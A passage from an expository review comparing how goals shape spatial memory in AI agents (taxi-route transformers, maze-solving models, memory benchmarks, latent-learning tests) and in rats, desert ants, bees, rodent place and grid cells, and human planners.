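| Turns matched to the intersection they lead to | 23.5% | 12.2% | 89.2% |
| Intersections with the full set of legal turns correct | 18.1% | 22.3% | 99.4% |
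| Median error when steering the model by its sense of goal direction | 25.8° | 23.2° | 18.1° |

The last row covers the goal compass, Beckmann and colleagues' term for a pattern of activation that encodes the direction of the destination. All three models have a working compass, but only the random-walk model also has a good map. A compass and some knowledge of likely turns are apparently enough to produce shortest paths, at least when nobody interferes.

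The result in the first row depends partly on the method, which compares each activation with the average for every intersection. On the shortest-path model, this method was right 54% of the time in a separate test, while a trained decoder was right 92% of the time, close to what Vafa and colleagues had found. So the model does hold information about its position. But the trained decoder's patterns were even worse than the averages for moving the taxi to a new position, so the patterns that were better for reading the model's position had less influence on its behaviour.

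The comparison between columns is also imperfect, because the shortest-path model is much smaller than the other two and had far less data. The noisy-path model is a better match for the random-walk model. It has the same design and processed more text, about 8.4 billion tokens against 4.7 billion, but still has no good map. However, its training set contained fewer distinct routes, and random walks may cover the streets more evenly. The routes a model learns from can therefore determine whether it acquires a map, but it remains unclear whether this is because of their purpose or their variety.

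Beckmann and colleagues tracked a smaller random-walk model during training. It learned what it needed for the next move, which turns were legal and which way the destination lay, well before it could reliably tell individual intersections apart. They also compared two small models with the same design and data, one of which was also trained to predict its own next internal state. A decoder matched turns to the right next intersection 95% of the time in the model with this added objective and 82% of the time in the other. As with the forager, an added objective made spatial information easier to decode, although a different test of the same street connections gave the opposite result.

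### Mazes that arrive before the goal

In *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*, Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) seem to offer the clearest evidence that a transformer can keep a whole map. They trained small transformers on mazes of up to 6 by 6 cells. The input lists every pair of connected cells in random order, followed by the start and the target, and the transformer has to write out the path. The two best models solved 96.6% and 94.3% of mazes.

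Two neighboring cells in the maze are connected if there is no wall between them. In the first layer, attention gathers information about each connected pair at the semicolon that follows it. To read the result, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites the activations as a longer list in which most entries are zero. In one model, almost every connection in the maze had its own entry. In the other, each connection had its own entry plus one that all connections shared.

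Spies and colleagues then altered these entries to see how the route changed. When they switched on the entry for a connection that didn't exist, the model could draw a path through the wall. Adding connections worked better than removing them. In the model with the shared entry, adding worked in 35% of cases, while removing always failed because the test mazes for removal had more connections than that model could handle.

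This is much stronger evidence than a decoder's score, since changing the map changed the behaviour. But these models read the connections before the start and the target, and they can attend only to earlier input, so they have little basis for discarding any connection as irrelevant. Similarly, the agent in the hand-counted maze had to remember all nine niches when it would learn only at the goal which one to visit. In the taxi texts, by contrast, the destination comes first. Spies and colleagues' experiments do not show whether the models stop representing the irrelevant connections once they have read the target.

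The form of the input also matters for general-purpose language models. Li and Zhu (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, found that Google's Gemini solved 80–86% of small mazes when it received them as lists of connections, but only 16–34% as visual grids. They conclude that language models do not develop robust spatial world models, but the result can't show whether Gemini has trouble reading the grid or reasoning about the maze afterwards.

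### When notes replace the history

Long tasks can produce more text than a model can conveniently reread, so designers often give language-model agents a shorter record. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking on Maps*, had agents explore small city maps, seeing only their immediate surroundings, and then questioned them about directions, distances and routes. How the agents explored had little effect on their answers, but keeping their memory as an ordered record or a graph of connected places made them substantially better at planning routes.

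*Learning Compact State Abstractions for LLM Agents* (2026) goes further and replaces the history with a small set of facts, using a program learned for each type of task. When the agent has to find an object in a simulated house and put it somewhere, the program records the agent's location, the places it has searched, the target location, what it is carrying and its progress. The program discards each observation after extracting what the task needs. Most of the facts it keeps are useful, since hiding one group at a time lowered success for seven of the eight groups, by up to 36 percentage points.

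This memory would record that the agent had already searched the box room, but not the route it took around the room. Unlike a transformer with its full history, the agent could not look back to recover that route.

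## Learning what is not yet rewarded: rats and artificial agents

An agent that remembers only what its present task needs can do badly when the task changes. Suppose the agent in the flat has only ever had to reach the kitchen, and someone then sends it to fetch a suitcase from the box room. It will do better if it had already noticed the suitcase, even though there was no reward for doing so at the time. Psychologists call this latent learning and have tested rats for it since the 1920s. The results helped convince Tolman that rats build maps.

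### Rats that found no food

In 1929, Blodgett ran three groups of rats once a day through a maze of six units, each with a true path and a blind alley. The first group found food at the end every time. The second group found food there only from the seventh day on. Until then, they ate in their home cages about two hours after each run. The third group first found food on the third day. Blodgett scored the rats by how often they entered a blind alley.

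The rats' errors hardly fell while the maze held no food, but dropped sharply over the days after they first found food there. Tolman and Honzik got similar results in 1930 with larger groups and a 14-unit maze. One group found food every day, one never did, and one first found it on day 11. According to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*, a textbook figure based on their data, the third group did as well as the first from day 12 on, although it had had only one rewarded run by then and the first group had had eleven. The third group found the food only at the end of the run on day 11, so day 12 was their first run with much reason to avoid the blind alleys.

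Tolman concluded that the rats had been learning the layout all along, including where many of the blind alleys were. The experiments suggest that rats learn that an alley is closed before that knowledge is useful. They can't show whether rats also remember what they did inside, because the score only measures whether a rat goes in again. A rat could get a perfect score by remembering only which alleys were closed. So the experiments don't show that rats remember what fades from the blind agent's memory of the box room, its equivalent of a blind alley.

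Tolman thought that the best demonstration came from Spence and Lippitt at the University of Iowa. Their maze was a simple Y with food at the end of the left arm and water at the end of the right. For seven days, rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty made four runs a day, two to each side. They ran willingly because the experimenters afterwards moved them from the end box to a cage with other rats. The experimenters then made half the rats hungry and the other half thirsty. On the first run after this change, the hungry rats went to the food side more often than not, and the thirsty rats to the water side. They had apparently learned where the food and water were while they wanted neither.

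### Explanations without a map

Many psychologists of the time explained learning as strengthening connections between stimuli and responses, and many of them thought only reward could strengthen these connections. Tolman's favourite evidence came from an opponent, Spence, whom *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, a personal history of the field, describes as perhaps the most prominent researcher in this tradition.

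Jensen (1957), in *The Effects of Blinds and Frequency in Latent Learning*, considered the explanation by Meehl and MacCorquodale the most satisfactory of this kind. It relies on a rule from the psychologist Clark Hull's theory of learning, which in simplified form is

tendency to take a path = drive × habit strength

On this account, a rat that wanders through the maze without food still forms a slightly stronger habit of taking the true path, perhaps because it dislikes being confined in a blind alley. Suppose its habit strength is 6 for the true path and 5 for the blind alley. With a drive of 1, the two tendencies differ by only 1, which has little effect on the rat's behavior. When the rat finds food, the maze begins to arouse a drive for food. If the total drive rises to 3, the difference also rises to 3 and the rat makes fewer errors, although it has learned nothing new about the layout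 and has no map.

This explanation requires that rats have some preference for the true path before they find food. Jensen notes that rats do begin to avoid blind alleys after as little as 15 minutes, so the learning was never entirely hidden. The explanation also requires that the rats have not already found food in that maze or one much like it, because otherwise the maze would arouse the extra drive from the start. Jensen tested this second requirement by letting rats find food in a small, similar maze before they explored a larger one without food for six hours over two days. In 16 test runs with food, they still did better than rats that had explored only the small maze.

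The Y-maze result is even harder for Meehl and MacCorquodale to explain. The rats had made equal numbers of runs to both sides, for the same mild reward, so neither habit should have been stronger. Multiplying two equal habits by a larger drive can't explain why hungry rats went left and thirsty rats went right. However, although this is the most intuitive demonstration of latent learning, Jensen describes the results of such experiments, in which rats pass food or water that they don't currently want, as highly contradictory. Results from experiments like Blodgett's were more consistent.

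Edwin Guthrie's theory left out reward and attributed learning to events happening close together. It seemed to predict that unrewarded rats would perform as well as rewarded ones from the start, but they did not. Jensen favoured a related theory that avoided this problem. It holds that a rat shut in a blind alley loses interest in what it finds there and later avoids the alley. It also holds that the maze forces the rat to spend more time on the true path, which strengthens its habit of following that path.

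To test this theory, Jensen ran two more experiments. In one, the rats explored only the true path, with all the blind alleys closed, and gained no measurable advantage once the alleys opened. In the other, they explored an open maze with many routes and no dead ends, and gained no measurable advantage either. Jensen argued that a rat with a map should have benefited from exploring the open maze.

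These two results are weaker evidence than the first, because small groups can easily fail to show a real difference. A rat also couldn't learn from a map of the true path that a newly opened alley is a dead end, and a map may save little effort when many routes lead to the food. Still, Jensen's experiments suggest that much of what rats learned in the usual maze was which turns to avoid. By 1951, a review of latent learning listed 76 references, and researchers still disagreed on whether the rats' behavior required a map.

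### Narrow maps and broad ones

Tolman argued in 1948 that latent learning does not show how wide a rat's map is. A rat could improve overnight with only a strip map, a single path to the goal. An experimenter can tell a strip map from a broad one only by changing the maze and observing the rat's behaviour. This reliance on behaviour fits Delmore's argument against the common view that Tolman's article marks a break with behaviourism.

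In one such test, Tolman, Ritchie and Kalish taught rats a roundabout route across a circular table and along an alley to food. After 12 runs, they blocked the alley and added a fan of straight paths leading off the table. The rats tried a few inches of nearly every path before running the full length of one. The most popular path led to a spot about four inches short of the food box's old entrance. A light also shone along the last stretch towards the food, so some rats may have headed for the light.

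In a second experiment, Ritchie trained 50 rats to find food at one end or the other of a T, then rotated the start and the table 180 degrees and again offered a fan of paths. Of the 42 rats that chose a path, most ran towards the correct side of the room rather than straight towards the exact place. Their maps were wider than a strip but not accurate enough to plot a direct course.

Tolman thought four conditions make maps narrower: brain damage, too few cues in the surroundings, too much repetition of the original path, and overly strong motivation or frustration. He supported the last with the observation that very strongly motivated rats have great trouble relearning when their old path stops working. He then used it to explain human troubles including regression to childish behaviour and hatred of outsiders, in an argument he admitted was brief and dogmatic.

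Tolman's list is an early statement of the idea that pursuing a goal can narrow a map, but it concerns how intensely and repetitively an animal pursues the goal, not whether the map keeps only what the goal requires. The point about repetition has held up rather well in artificial agents. The agents that Wijmans and colleagues trained in a single building learned its shortest routes almost perfectly but never reached the goal in a new one. The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on shortest taxi routes usually failed after one forced wrong turn, while the one trained on random walks could recover. Repetition alone is not enough to produce a strip map, though. The main blind agent also practiced a great deal, but in hundreds of buildings and from many starting points, so it had little chance to overlearn any one path.

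### Storing objects before they matter

Wayne, Hung and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Predictive Memory in a Goal-Directed Agent*, devised a latent-learning test for artificial agents in a simulated T-maze. Each episode has three phases:

1. The agent explores the maze with the doors to both arm rooms open. Each room contains a random object that the agent can't collect. To move on, the agent has to collect four apples, worth one point each.
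2. The agent walks down a long corridor and collects more apples.
3. The agent is back in the T-maze, where a glass case displays one of the two objects. The doors are now closed, and the agent can open only one. It earns ten points for collecting the object in the case and loses three for collecting the other.

Wayne and colleagues compared three agents. Two learned from reward alone. One had an LSTM, and the other also had an external memory, a table that gains an entry at every step and that the network can search later. The third agent, MERLIN, had a similar table, but a separate part of its network determined what went into it. That part compressed each observation from roughly 10,000 numbers to 200. It was trained to predict the next compressed observation from earlier ones, to reconstruct what the agent saw and did, and to predict future reward. Another part chose the actions and could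 read the table, but its training did not affect what the table stored.

MERLIN learned to choose the right room. The other two agents did no better than chance in phase 3, which would earn them an average of 3.5 points. When MERLIN saw the glass case, its lookup favoured the memory it had stored in phase 1 as it approached the same object. A decoder could identify which arm held that object almost without error from what MERLIN looked up.

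An important difference from latent learning in rats is that every training episode ended with phase 3, so the objects did affect the agent's reward, even though they were worth nothing when the agent first saw them. Blodgett's rats had no such training. The test is closer to the last task in the hand-counted maze, where the agent learns which niche to visit only when it reaches the goal.

The agents trained on reward failed to store the objects, even though they were relevant to the goal, partly because training traced each error back through only 20 steps, or about 1.3 seconds. The corridor took longer than that to cross, so a mistake in phase 3 could never directly change what the agent had stored in phase 1. MERLIN did not depend on that error signal, because its training to predict and reconstruct led it to store each object immediately.

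A longer training window would not have solved every problem. Wayne and colleagues also tested the agents on a card-matching game in which the window covered the whole episode. The agents trained on reward alone still failed, while MERLIN found the best strategy. They argue that reward is an indirect and inefficient way to learn what to store. Reward can still train a long memory in a suitable task, as it did in the blind agent, perhaps because remembering a wall often helps within a few steps.

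Reward also shaped MERLIN's memory, which had to predict future reward. In navigation tasks, Wayne and colleagues varied the weight of this prediction in training from 0.1 to 1,000. At low weights, the images they decoded from MERLIN's predictions were fairly sharp. As the weight rose, the images deteriorated, and a larger share of the information in the compressed observations concerned future reward. The memory became insensitive to reward at very low weights and to everything else at very high ones, and MERLIN performed best at intermediate weights.

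This comparison comes closer than most to showing that the training objective causes the selection, because only the weight on reward changes while the network and task stay the same. It shows that weighting reward more heavily can make an agent's memory lose other information about the surroundings, and that this loss can leave the agent worse off. It doesn't compare two different goals.

### Objects that were never a target

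Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues (2025) built a closer parallel to the rat experiments in *Latent learning*. In their test, an agent passes an object many times without having to find it, and then has to find it. They argue that what a network learns in its weights is tied too closely to the task it was doing at the time.

Lampinen and colleagues start from a simple model of a task. A network receives an input *x* and a task cue *t*, and learns to produce the right output, *f*(*x*, *t*). In a maze, *x* is what the agent has seen so far, *t* might be "go to the blue pyramid", and *f*(*x*, *t*) is the best next step. If the agent has also passed a red sphere, *x* contains information that would help with another task, *t*′, "go to the red sphere". The researchers claim that training on *t* generally doesn't store that information in the weights in a form that helps with *t*′ later. This can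 happen even if the agent could easily find the sphere with the earlier walk still in its input.

The mazes are grids of rooms, each with three by three floor cells, and the agent sees only the five by five cells around it. Each maze contains 20 objects. During training, 15 of them serve as targets, while the agent only ever passes the other five. The five differ from maze to maze, so an object that is never a target in one maze can be a target in another, and the agent knows in general how to look for it. There are two versions of the experiment:

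| | Reinforcement learning | Imitation |
|---|---|---|
| Mazes | 3,072, some much more common than others | 100, all equally common |
| Size | 7 by 7 rooms | 5 by 5 rooms |
| What the agent receives | An image | Text characters |
| What it learns from | Reward, plus reconstructing its own inputs | Examples of optimal routes |
| Targets per episode | Five in a row, in the same maze | One |

In both versions, the agents did far better at reaching the 15 trained targets, even from new starting points, than at reaching the five objects they had only passed. They sometimes reached these five, but an agent can find an object by searching the maze, so the successes don't show that it remembered where the object was.

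The agents in the reinforcement-learning version were trained to reconstruct what they saw, including the objects they passed, as well as to earn reward. This kind of training helped make MERLIN's memory work, but here it didn't make these objects easy to find in a later episode. A network can evidently process an object well enough to reproduce its image without storing its location in a usable form.

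Lampinen and colleagues show this more clearly in a task about secret codes. A transformer learned 4,096 codebooks, each of which replaces 40 symbols with others. For some codebooks, the training data included certain replacements in the definition but never in an encoding example. After training, the transformer could recite the full definition, and it could use those replacements when the definition was in its input, but otherwise it almost always failed to use them. Someone who tested only recitation would have overestimated what it could do.

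The researchers gave the agents a memory of past episodes. They supplied at least one relevant episode alongside the agent's current input, a method called oracle retrieval because the experimenters, not the agent, search the memory. This significantly improved performance on the passed-by objects in both versions, but the agents still did much worse on them than on the trained targets. Retrieval nearly solved the code task, where a transformer needs to recall only a few symbols instead of a long route.

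The gain in the mazes needs some qualification because, in the imitation version, the retrieved episodes had to come from the same maze, include the object and start at or near the agent's current position. An agent could do much of the task by following such an episode until the object came into view, which is closer to using a strip map than a broad one. In practice, an agent would also have to find the right episode by itself, a problem Lampinen and colleagues deliberately set aside.

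Retrieval also helped only when the agents had learned to use it. In the reinforcement-learning version, each episode normally had five targets in sequence, so something the agent passed on the way to the first could help it find the third. When the researchers trained agents on one target per episode, the agents still reached the trained objects but failed on the others, even with retrieval. Agents with retrieval also failed when they trained in 100 mazes instead of 3,072. As in the hand-counted maze, a series of different goals rewards an agent for using information that was useless when it first appeared.

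Lampinen and colleagues suggest that animals solve this problem partly with episodic memory, the memory of particular events, which depends on the hippocampus. In one experiment they cite, rats with hippocampal damage showed no latent learning, but in another, such rats showed some. Replaying past experience during training might also help. *Phasor Agents* (Trappe, 2026) reports a form of latent learning from replay in small networks of oscillators. But a designer who wants an agent to rehearse other goals in advance has to guess which ones will matter, whereas an agent can retrieve memories once the new goal is known.

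### Two places to lose a suitcase

The failure that Lampinen and colleagues found differs from the blind agent's loss of its excursions, though the two are easy to confuse. Suppose an agent trains for weeks in the same flat, always heading for the kitchen and often passing the suitcase. If it can't find the suitcase in a later episode, its weights didn't store the suitcase's location across episodes. The blind agent is in a new flat every episode, so if it loses the details of the box room before it reaches the kitchen, its hidden state didn't retain them within that episode.

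Rats don't start each day with a blank memory, so the mazes of Lampinen and colleagues are the better match for Blodgett's experiment. The T-maze of Wayne and colleagues tests memory within an episode, as does the blind agent's task. An agent could pass one test and fail the other, because it might remember a whole building only until the episode ends, or know a familiar building perfectly but remember nothing about a new one.

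The remedies differ too. Retrieval brings an old episode back into the agent's input, which turns a problem across episodes into one within an episode, but it can only bring back what was saved. In the reinforcement-learning version, Lampinen and colleagues saved the agent's internal states instead of its raw observations. Retrieving those states helped, so they must have held something useful about the passed-by objects or the layout around them. If a blind agent's final hidden state had already lost the path round the box room, retrieving that state later would not recover the path, but retrieving a record of the original observations would.

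### Facts that go out of date

Storing everything can also cause trouble, because some facts stop being true. Shchendrigin, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Retention Is Not Enough to Master Memory Tasks in Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether agents can replace old information with new. In their Endless T-Maze, the agent goes through a series of corridors. At the start of each corridor, it sees a cue for one step that indicates whether to turn left or right at the end. Each new cue makes the previous one useless. The agent gains one point for a correct turn and loses one for a wrong turn.

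They compared agents with four kinds of memory and an agent with none. The LSTM erases old memory through a learned "forget gate". Fast and Forgetful Memory (FFM) lets old traces fade according to a more fixed rule. Stable Hadamard Memory (SHM) stores information in a grid of numbers and learns which parts to strengthen or weaken. GTrXL is a transformer that caches its earlier internal states. The table gives the share of episodes in which the agent completed every corridor. The last column gives the score an agent would get by guessing each turn.

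| Corridors | Length of each | LSTM | FFM | SHM | GTrXL | No memory | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 100% | 100% | 84% | 43% | 50% | 50% |
| 10 | 10 | 83% | 73% | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0.1% |
| 1 | Varies, up to 10 | 100% | 100% | 91% | 57% | 24% | 50% |
| 3 | Varies, up to 10 | 98% | 0% | 6% | 16% | 0% | 12.5% |
| 10 | Varies, up to 10 | 100% | 0% | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0.1% |

An agent with one corridor only has to remember a cue, but with more corridors it also has to stop using old cues. FFM could do this when all the corridors had the same length but not when the lengths varied, while the LSTM did well in both cases. In a further comparison, a simple recurrent network without gates succeeded in only a few settings. A gated recurrent unit, which has fewer gates than an LSTM, did better but adapted less well than the LSTM to new corridor lengths. Shchendrigin and colleagues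 suggest that the LSTM's advantage comes from a learned ability to forget.

We can learn little about forgetting from the transformer's scores, because it was close to guessing even when it had only one cue to remember. Transformers remembered a cue for far longer in experiments by Ni and colleagues, so the training probably caused the poor result here. Shchendrigin and colleagues attribute it to the scarcity of rewards. They trained the agents with different software and settings, including much stronger encouragement of random exploration for the LSTM, so the ranking may not reflect memory alone.

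The blind agent also has an LSTM, so its network can learn to discard information. In the Endless T-Maze, training strongly favors discarding an old cue because it can make the agent turn the wrong way. The details of a walk round the box room are useless once the agent has left, but they do no harm. The benchmark shows that an LSTM can learn to drop information that would cause errors, but not whether training also removes harmless information.

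A second benchmark, Color-Cubes, is meant to test the opposite danger, which Shchendrigin and colleagues describe as once-irrelevant information suddenly becoming critical. The agent has to reach three coloured cubes on a five by five grid in a given order, learning each target only after reaching the previous one. Cubes that are not the current target sometimes jump to other cells. The agent sees the colours only at certain moments, such as when a new target appears. In the hardest version, the updates after a jump show the cubes' positions but not their colours, so the agent has to work out which cube has moved.

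Every agent scored zero on both the medium and the hardest versions. On a trivial version with a single cube, the LSTM succeeded in 52% of episodes and the other three agents with memory succeeded in all of them, which reverses their order in the Endless T-Maze. Shchendrigin and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that these memories fail when simply forgetting is not enough. The medium version may not test that well. When a new target appears there, the agent sees the colour and position of every cube again, and the target then stays put until the agent reaches it. An agent could succeed by remembering only the current target, without storing any fact about a cube before it mattered. The agents may therefore have failed this version more because they couldn't learn the task in two million steps than because they discarded facts too soon.

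## How goals shape spatial memory in ants, rodents and people

Researchers can't list every reward that shaped an animal's memory, as designers can for an artificial agent, because evolution shaped that memory as much as the animal's own experience did. They can still compare what the animal needs for a task with what it remembers, or with the differences its neurons respond to. The desert ant is a convenient first case because one of its memories holds little more than the way home.

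### The ant's home vector

Desert ants of the genus *Cataglyphis* look for food on salt pans with few landmarks. *Path integration in a three-dimensional world* reports that their trips can be up to 1,200 metres long. An ant wanders until it finds food, then heads almost straight for its nest. It does this by path integration, which *Vector-based navigation in desert ants* describes as running constantly while the ant moves. The ant takes its directions mostly from the sky and seems to judge distance largely by something like counting its steps. The result is a home vector, the distance and direction of the nest.

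Suppose an ant walks 50 metres north, 30 metres east and 10 metres south before it finds a dead beetle. With each leg written as (metres east, metres north), its position relative to the nest is

(0, 50) + (30, 0) + (0, −10) = (30, 40)

The home vector points the other way, (−30, −40), which is about 37° west of due south. The straight route home is √(30² + 40²) = 50 metres long, although the ant has walked 90 metres.

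It never has to store the three legs, because a running total is enough: (0, 50) after the first leg, (30, 50) after the second and (30, 40) after the third. An ant that had simply walked 30 metres east and 40 metres north would have the same total. If the first ant had also gone round the inside of a hollow, five metres square, and come out where it went in, the loop would have added

(0, 5) + (5, 0) + (0, −5) + (−5, 0) = (0, 0)

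So a perfect home vector contains no trace of an excursion or of any hills crossed along the way. *Desert ants do not acquire and use a three-dimensional global vector* explains that an ant crossing a series of hills walks farther than the horizontal distance, yet its home vector is still correct.

Real ants only approximate this sum. In 1988, Martin Müller and Rüdiger Wehner manipulated the ants' outward routes, found small, systematic errors in their headings home, and concluded that the ants use a simpler calculation than true vector addition. According to *A simple mathematical model using centred loops and random perturbations*, errors also grow with the duration of the trip, so the ants need a backup. If an ant doesn't find its nest where it expects to, it searches in a widening spiral.

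The ant's home vector keeps no record of the loop round the hollow, much as the box room fades from the blind agent's memory. But the vector loses the straight legs just as completely, so it isn't selective in the way the agent's memory seems to be. The blind agent's simulator already supplies the equivalent of a home vector. Anything the agent's hidden state holds about walls and past positions is information that a home vector couldn't provide.

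An ant with an empty vector may still remember the hollow, because *Cataglyphis* also uses landmarks where there are any and may have learned what the hollow looks like. *Geometrical multiscale tortuosity of desert ant walking trajectories* notes that path integration can take an ant back to a rich source of food as well as to the nest, so the ant must keep at least one other vector after it gets home.

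### Do insects have maps?

Researchers disagree about whether insects combine these memories into a map. *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* gives a minimal definition that most of them would accept, under which an animal has a map if it represents several locations in a single coordinate system and can work out a path between any two.

In *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, Cruse and Wehner (2011) argue that insects can navigate without a cognitive map. They built an artificial neural network that combines path integration with a bank of independent landmark memories. A separate motivation network helps determine which memory is active, so the simulated insect uses the memory that suits its current goal without combining them all.

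*What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution* describes an experiment that supports the same conclusion. Ants learned one route from the nest to food and a different route back. When the experimenters put a homebound ant on its outward route, it got lost, although it had walked that route many times. With a map, it could have followed the route in reverse to the nest. The ant could apparently use what it knew about the route only to get to the food.

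The best evidence on the other side comes from honeybees. Researchers have tracked individual bees across open country by radar, and *Navigation outside of the box* reports that the bees take flexible shortcuts between several feeders and the hive. They also combine their own experience with directions from another bee's dance. Menzel (2023) proposes in *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* that a bee stores aerial views of the landscape, tied to compass directions, and that these views form a network of places.

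But a shortcut alone doesn't prove that an animal has a map, as *Navigating space and the developing mind* points out. Suppose a bee remembers one vector from the hive to feeder A, (30, 40), and another to feeder B, (30, −20). To fly from A to B, it can subtract the first from the second:

(30, −20) − (30, 40) = (0, −60)

It should fly 60 metres south. The flight is new, but the bee needs no information about the ground in between.

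Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, found that walking bumblebees kept several vectors in long-term memory at once and could recall them at a familiar place to get home. The researchers call this a plausible foundation for more complex navigation, but describe the existence of insect maps as "highly contentious". *Unpacking the navigation toolbox* treats such a set of vectors as a halfway case, since it need not represent the whole space in one frame of reference.

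A map made only of vectors would be extremely dependent on goals, because it would contain the places the insect had reason to visit and nothing about what lies between them. Unlike such a map, the blind agent's memory lets a decoder recover some of the open floor around its path.

### Place cells that distinguish journeys

In rodents, researchers can record directly from place cells in the hippocampus and grid cells in the nearby entorhinal cortex. Each place cell fires mainly when the animal is in a particular area, called the cell's "place field". If place and grid cells signalled only the animal's location, their firing would not depend on the purpose of its journey.

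In *Hippocampal neurons encode information about different types of memory episodes*, Wood, Dudchenko and colleagues (2000) recorded hippocampal cells in rats that ran repeatedly up the central stem of a T-maze, turning left and right alternately at the top. Two-thirds of the cells fired differently on the stem in left-turn trials than in right-turn trials, even after the researchers allowed for differences in speed, heading and exact position. Some of the other cells appeared to fire alike in both kinds of trial.

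Such cells could be signalling the turn the rat intends to make, as researchers often describe them, or where the rat has just been. Strict alternation can't separate the two, because every left turn follows a right turn. Other recordings suggest that both matter, and that the start of a journey can affect firing even when the rat makes a detour on the way. In either case, the cells still carried information about the place as well as the journey.

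Sun, Winnubst and colleagues (2025), in *Learning produces an orthogonalized state machine in the hippocampus*, watched such distinctions develop. Eleven mice ran along a virtual corridor while a microscope recorded thousands of neurons in each mouse. A pattern on the wall near the start showed whether water would be available at a near or a far reward zone. The two versions of the corridor otherwise looked the same, and each had four stretches of identical grey wall.

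At first, the neurons responded fairly similarly in all the grey stretches. Over several days, their responses to different stretches of the same corridor became distinct. Their responses to the two versions of the corridor then diverged too, usually first in the area just before the far reward zone and later in the area just before the near one. Meanwhile, the mice learned to lick only where there would be water.

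At the beginning and end of the corridor, however, most mice's neurons continued to respond alike in both versions. The researchers think this is because, once a mouse has had its water, the type of trial it has just finished no longer matters, and it knows nothing about the next trial until it sees the next pattern. This is the closest parallel in animals to the merging of histories in the hand-counted maze.

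Training may not have caused all of this merging, because the two responses at the end of the corridor were similar from the first session and did not change significantly. At the beginning, however, they became more alike as the mice learned. The neurons stopped distinguishing between the types of trial but still responded differently to the beginning and end of the corridor.

Sun and colleagues also trained artificial networks to predict what a mouse would see next. LSTMs, the type of network in the blind agent, predicted accurately, but their responses to the look-alike places stayed highly correlated. This is possible because a network's output depends on only some features of its internal activity, so two hidden states can be nearly the same and still differ in the few features that matter for the prediction. The researchers had to add a penalty for similar activity before the LSTMs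 separated the two corridors as the mice did.

A mouse and an LSTM can therefore both distinguish two situations but encode them very differently. Of the models tested, only a statistical model that infers hidden states from sequences of observations reproduced the order in which the mice's responses separated. The blind agent might behave differently from these LSTMs, since it learned from reward instead of prediction.

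### Maps that bend towards food

Goals can also change the shape of a spatial code. Boccara, Nardin and colleagues (2019), in *The entorhinal cognitive map is attracted to goals*, trained four rats to find three food pellets hidden in new places each day on a round board with 177 wells. The researchers recorded neurons, including 56 grid cells, as the rats explored the board without food before and after learning that day's locations.

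In 89% of the grid cells, some or all of the firing fields (the places where the cell fired) moved towards a goal. This movement remained after the researchers corrected for the extra time the rats spent near the goals after learning. The study's supplement, *The Entorhinal Cognitive Map is Attracted to Goal* (2019), finds no significant change in the size, spacing or number of firing fields after learning, so the grid still covered the rest of the board after shifting towards the food.

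*Grid cells create “treasure map” in rat brain* (2019), an account from the team's own institute, IST Austria, reports that the grid cells' fields closest to a reward moved the most. The grid cells also kept their altered pattern overnight, while the place cells, which had shifted too, went back to normal. So a rat can keep an old goal in one part of its spatial memory after losing it from another.

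In the same year, Butler and colleagues compared rats that foraged freely with rats that had to remember the location of a reward. In *Remembered reward locations restructure entorhinal spatial maps*, they report that the entorhinal map reorganised around the remembered reward, which made it easier to decode a rat's position near that spot. This gain in precision near the goal does not necessarily mean a loss elsewhere.

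Place cells show a similar imbalance. In *Entorhinal cortex directs learning-related changes in CA1 representations*, mice first ran on a blank treadmill belt, with the reward's location varying from lap to lap. Their place fields covered the belt evenly. In *Mechanisms of experience-dependent place-cell referencing in hippocampal area CA1*, the reward was always at the same point on a belt with tactile cues. The fields still covered the whole belt but were denser near the reward. The comparison is only suggestive because the belts also differed, but in both cases the neurons represented places without a reward.

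Expecting a reward seems to have helped mice maintain their whole spatial map in a study by Krishnan, Heer and colleagues (2022), *Reward expectation extinction restructures and degrades CA1 spatial maps*. When the mice stopped expecting a reward, the extra coding of the reward site vanished, and place fields throughout the environment shifted more and became less reliable from one trial to the next. Inhibiting neurons that release dopamine, a chemical involved in reward, had largely the same effect. If the extra cells near the reward came at the expense of other places, the rest of the map should have improved when the reward stopped mattering.

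Studies disagree about whether place cells respond to goals. *Insensitivity of Place Cells to the Value of Spatial Goals* cites some experiments in which the goal made no difference, and others in which cells fired more as the animal approached the goal or their fields moved towards it. Task demands, the novelty of the goal and how often the animal repeats the same path may explain why the results vary.

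Golipour, Mozaffarilegha and colleagues (2026), in *Prefrontal–thalamic goal states organize spatially aligned hippocampal maps*, suggest how an animal could represent its goals without distorting its map. They recorded rats in one maze with several arrangements of goals. Hippocampal activity represented the current arrangement along a dimension largely independent of those for location, and the spatial maps for the different arrangements stayed aligned.

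### What people leave out

In 2004, Gabriele Janzen and Miranda van Turennout showed people a route through a virtual museum. Some objects stood at intersections, where a visitor has to choose a direction, and others at simple turns. When the viewers later saw the objects on their own in a brain scanner, the parahippocampal gyrus, a region next to the hippocampus, responded more strongly to objects from the intersections, even those the viewers had forgotten seeing. The brain had marked those objects as useful for navigation, but this does not show that it had lost the others.

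People also simplify a place when they plan. In 2022, Mark Ho and colleagues asked people to find their way round obstacles in small grid mazes, and then to rate how aware they had been of each obstacle. People tended to report less awareness of obstacles that made no difference to a good plan. The researchers explain this with a model in which a planner chooses a simplified version of the maze according to

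value of a simplified maze = quality of the plan it produces − cost of the obstacles it includes

Someone planning a walk to the kitchen might therefore ignore the furniture in the box room. This selection happens before the journey, whereas the blind agent walks round the box room first and its memory of the room fades afterwards. The model also includes a penalty that favours leaving things out, which the blind agent's reward does not explicitly include.

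Muhle-Karbe, Sheahan and colleagues tested most directly whether a goal changes a person's map in *Goal-seeking compresses neural codes for space in the human hippocampus* (2023). Their 27 participants moved a figure through four connected rooms, arranged two by two, and could see only the room they were in. Each room had a boulder, and two of the four boulders hid a reward. A picture at the start of each trial showed whether the rewards were in the same row or the same column, but not which row or column.

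If the picture meant "same column" and there was nothing under the boulder in the south-west room, both rewards had to be in the east. After a day of training, participants did 96 trials in a scanner and left the first room in the right direction about 75% of the time. For part of each trial, a computer took over the controls and usually moved the figure somewhere unhelpful. This ensured that people visited all the rooms about equally often under both kinds of cue.

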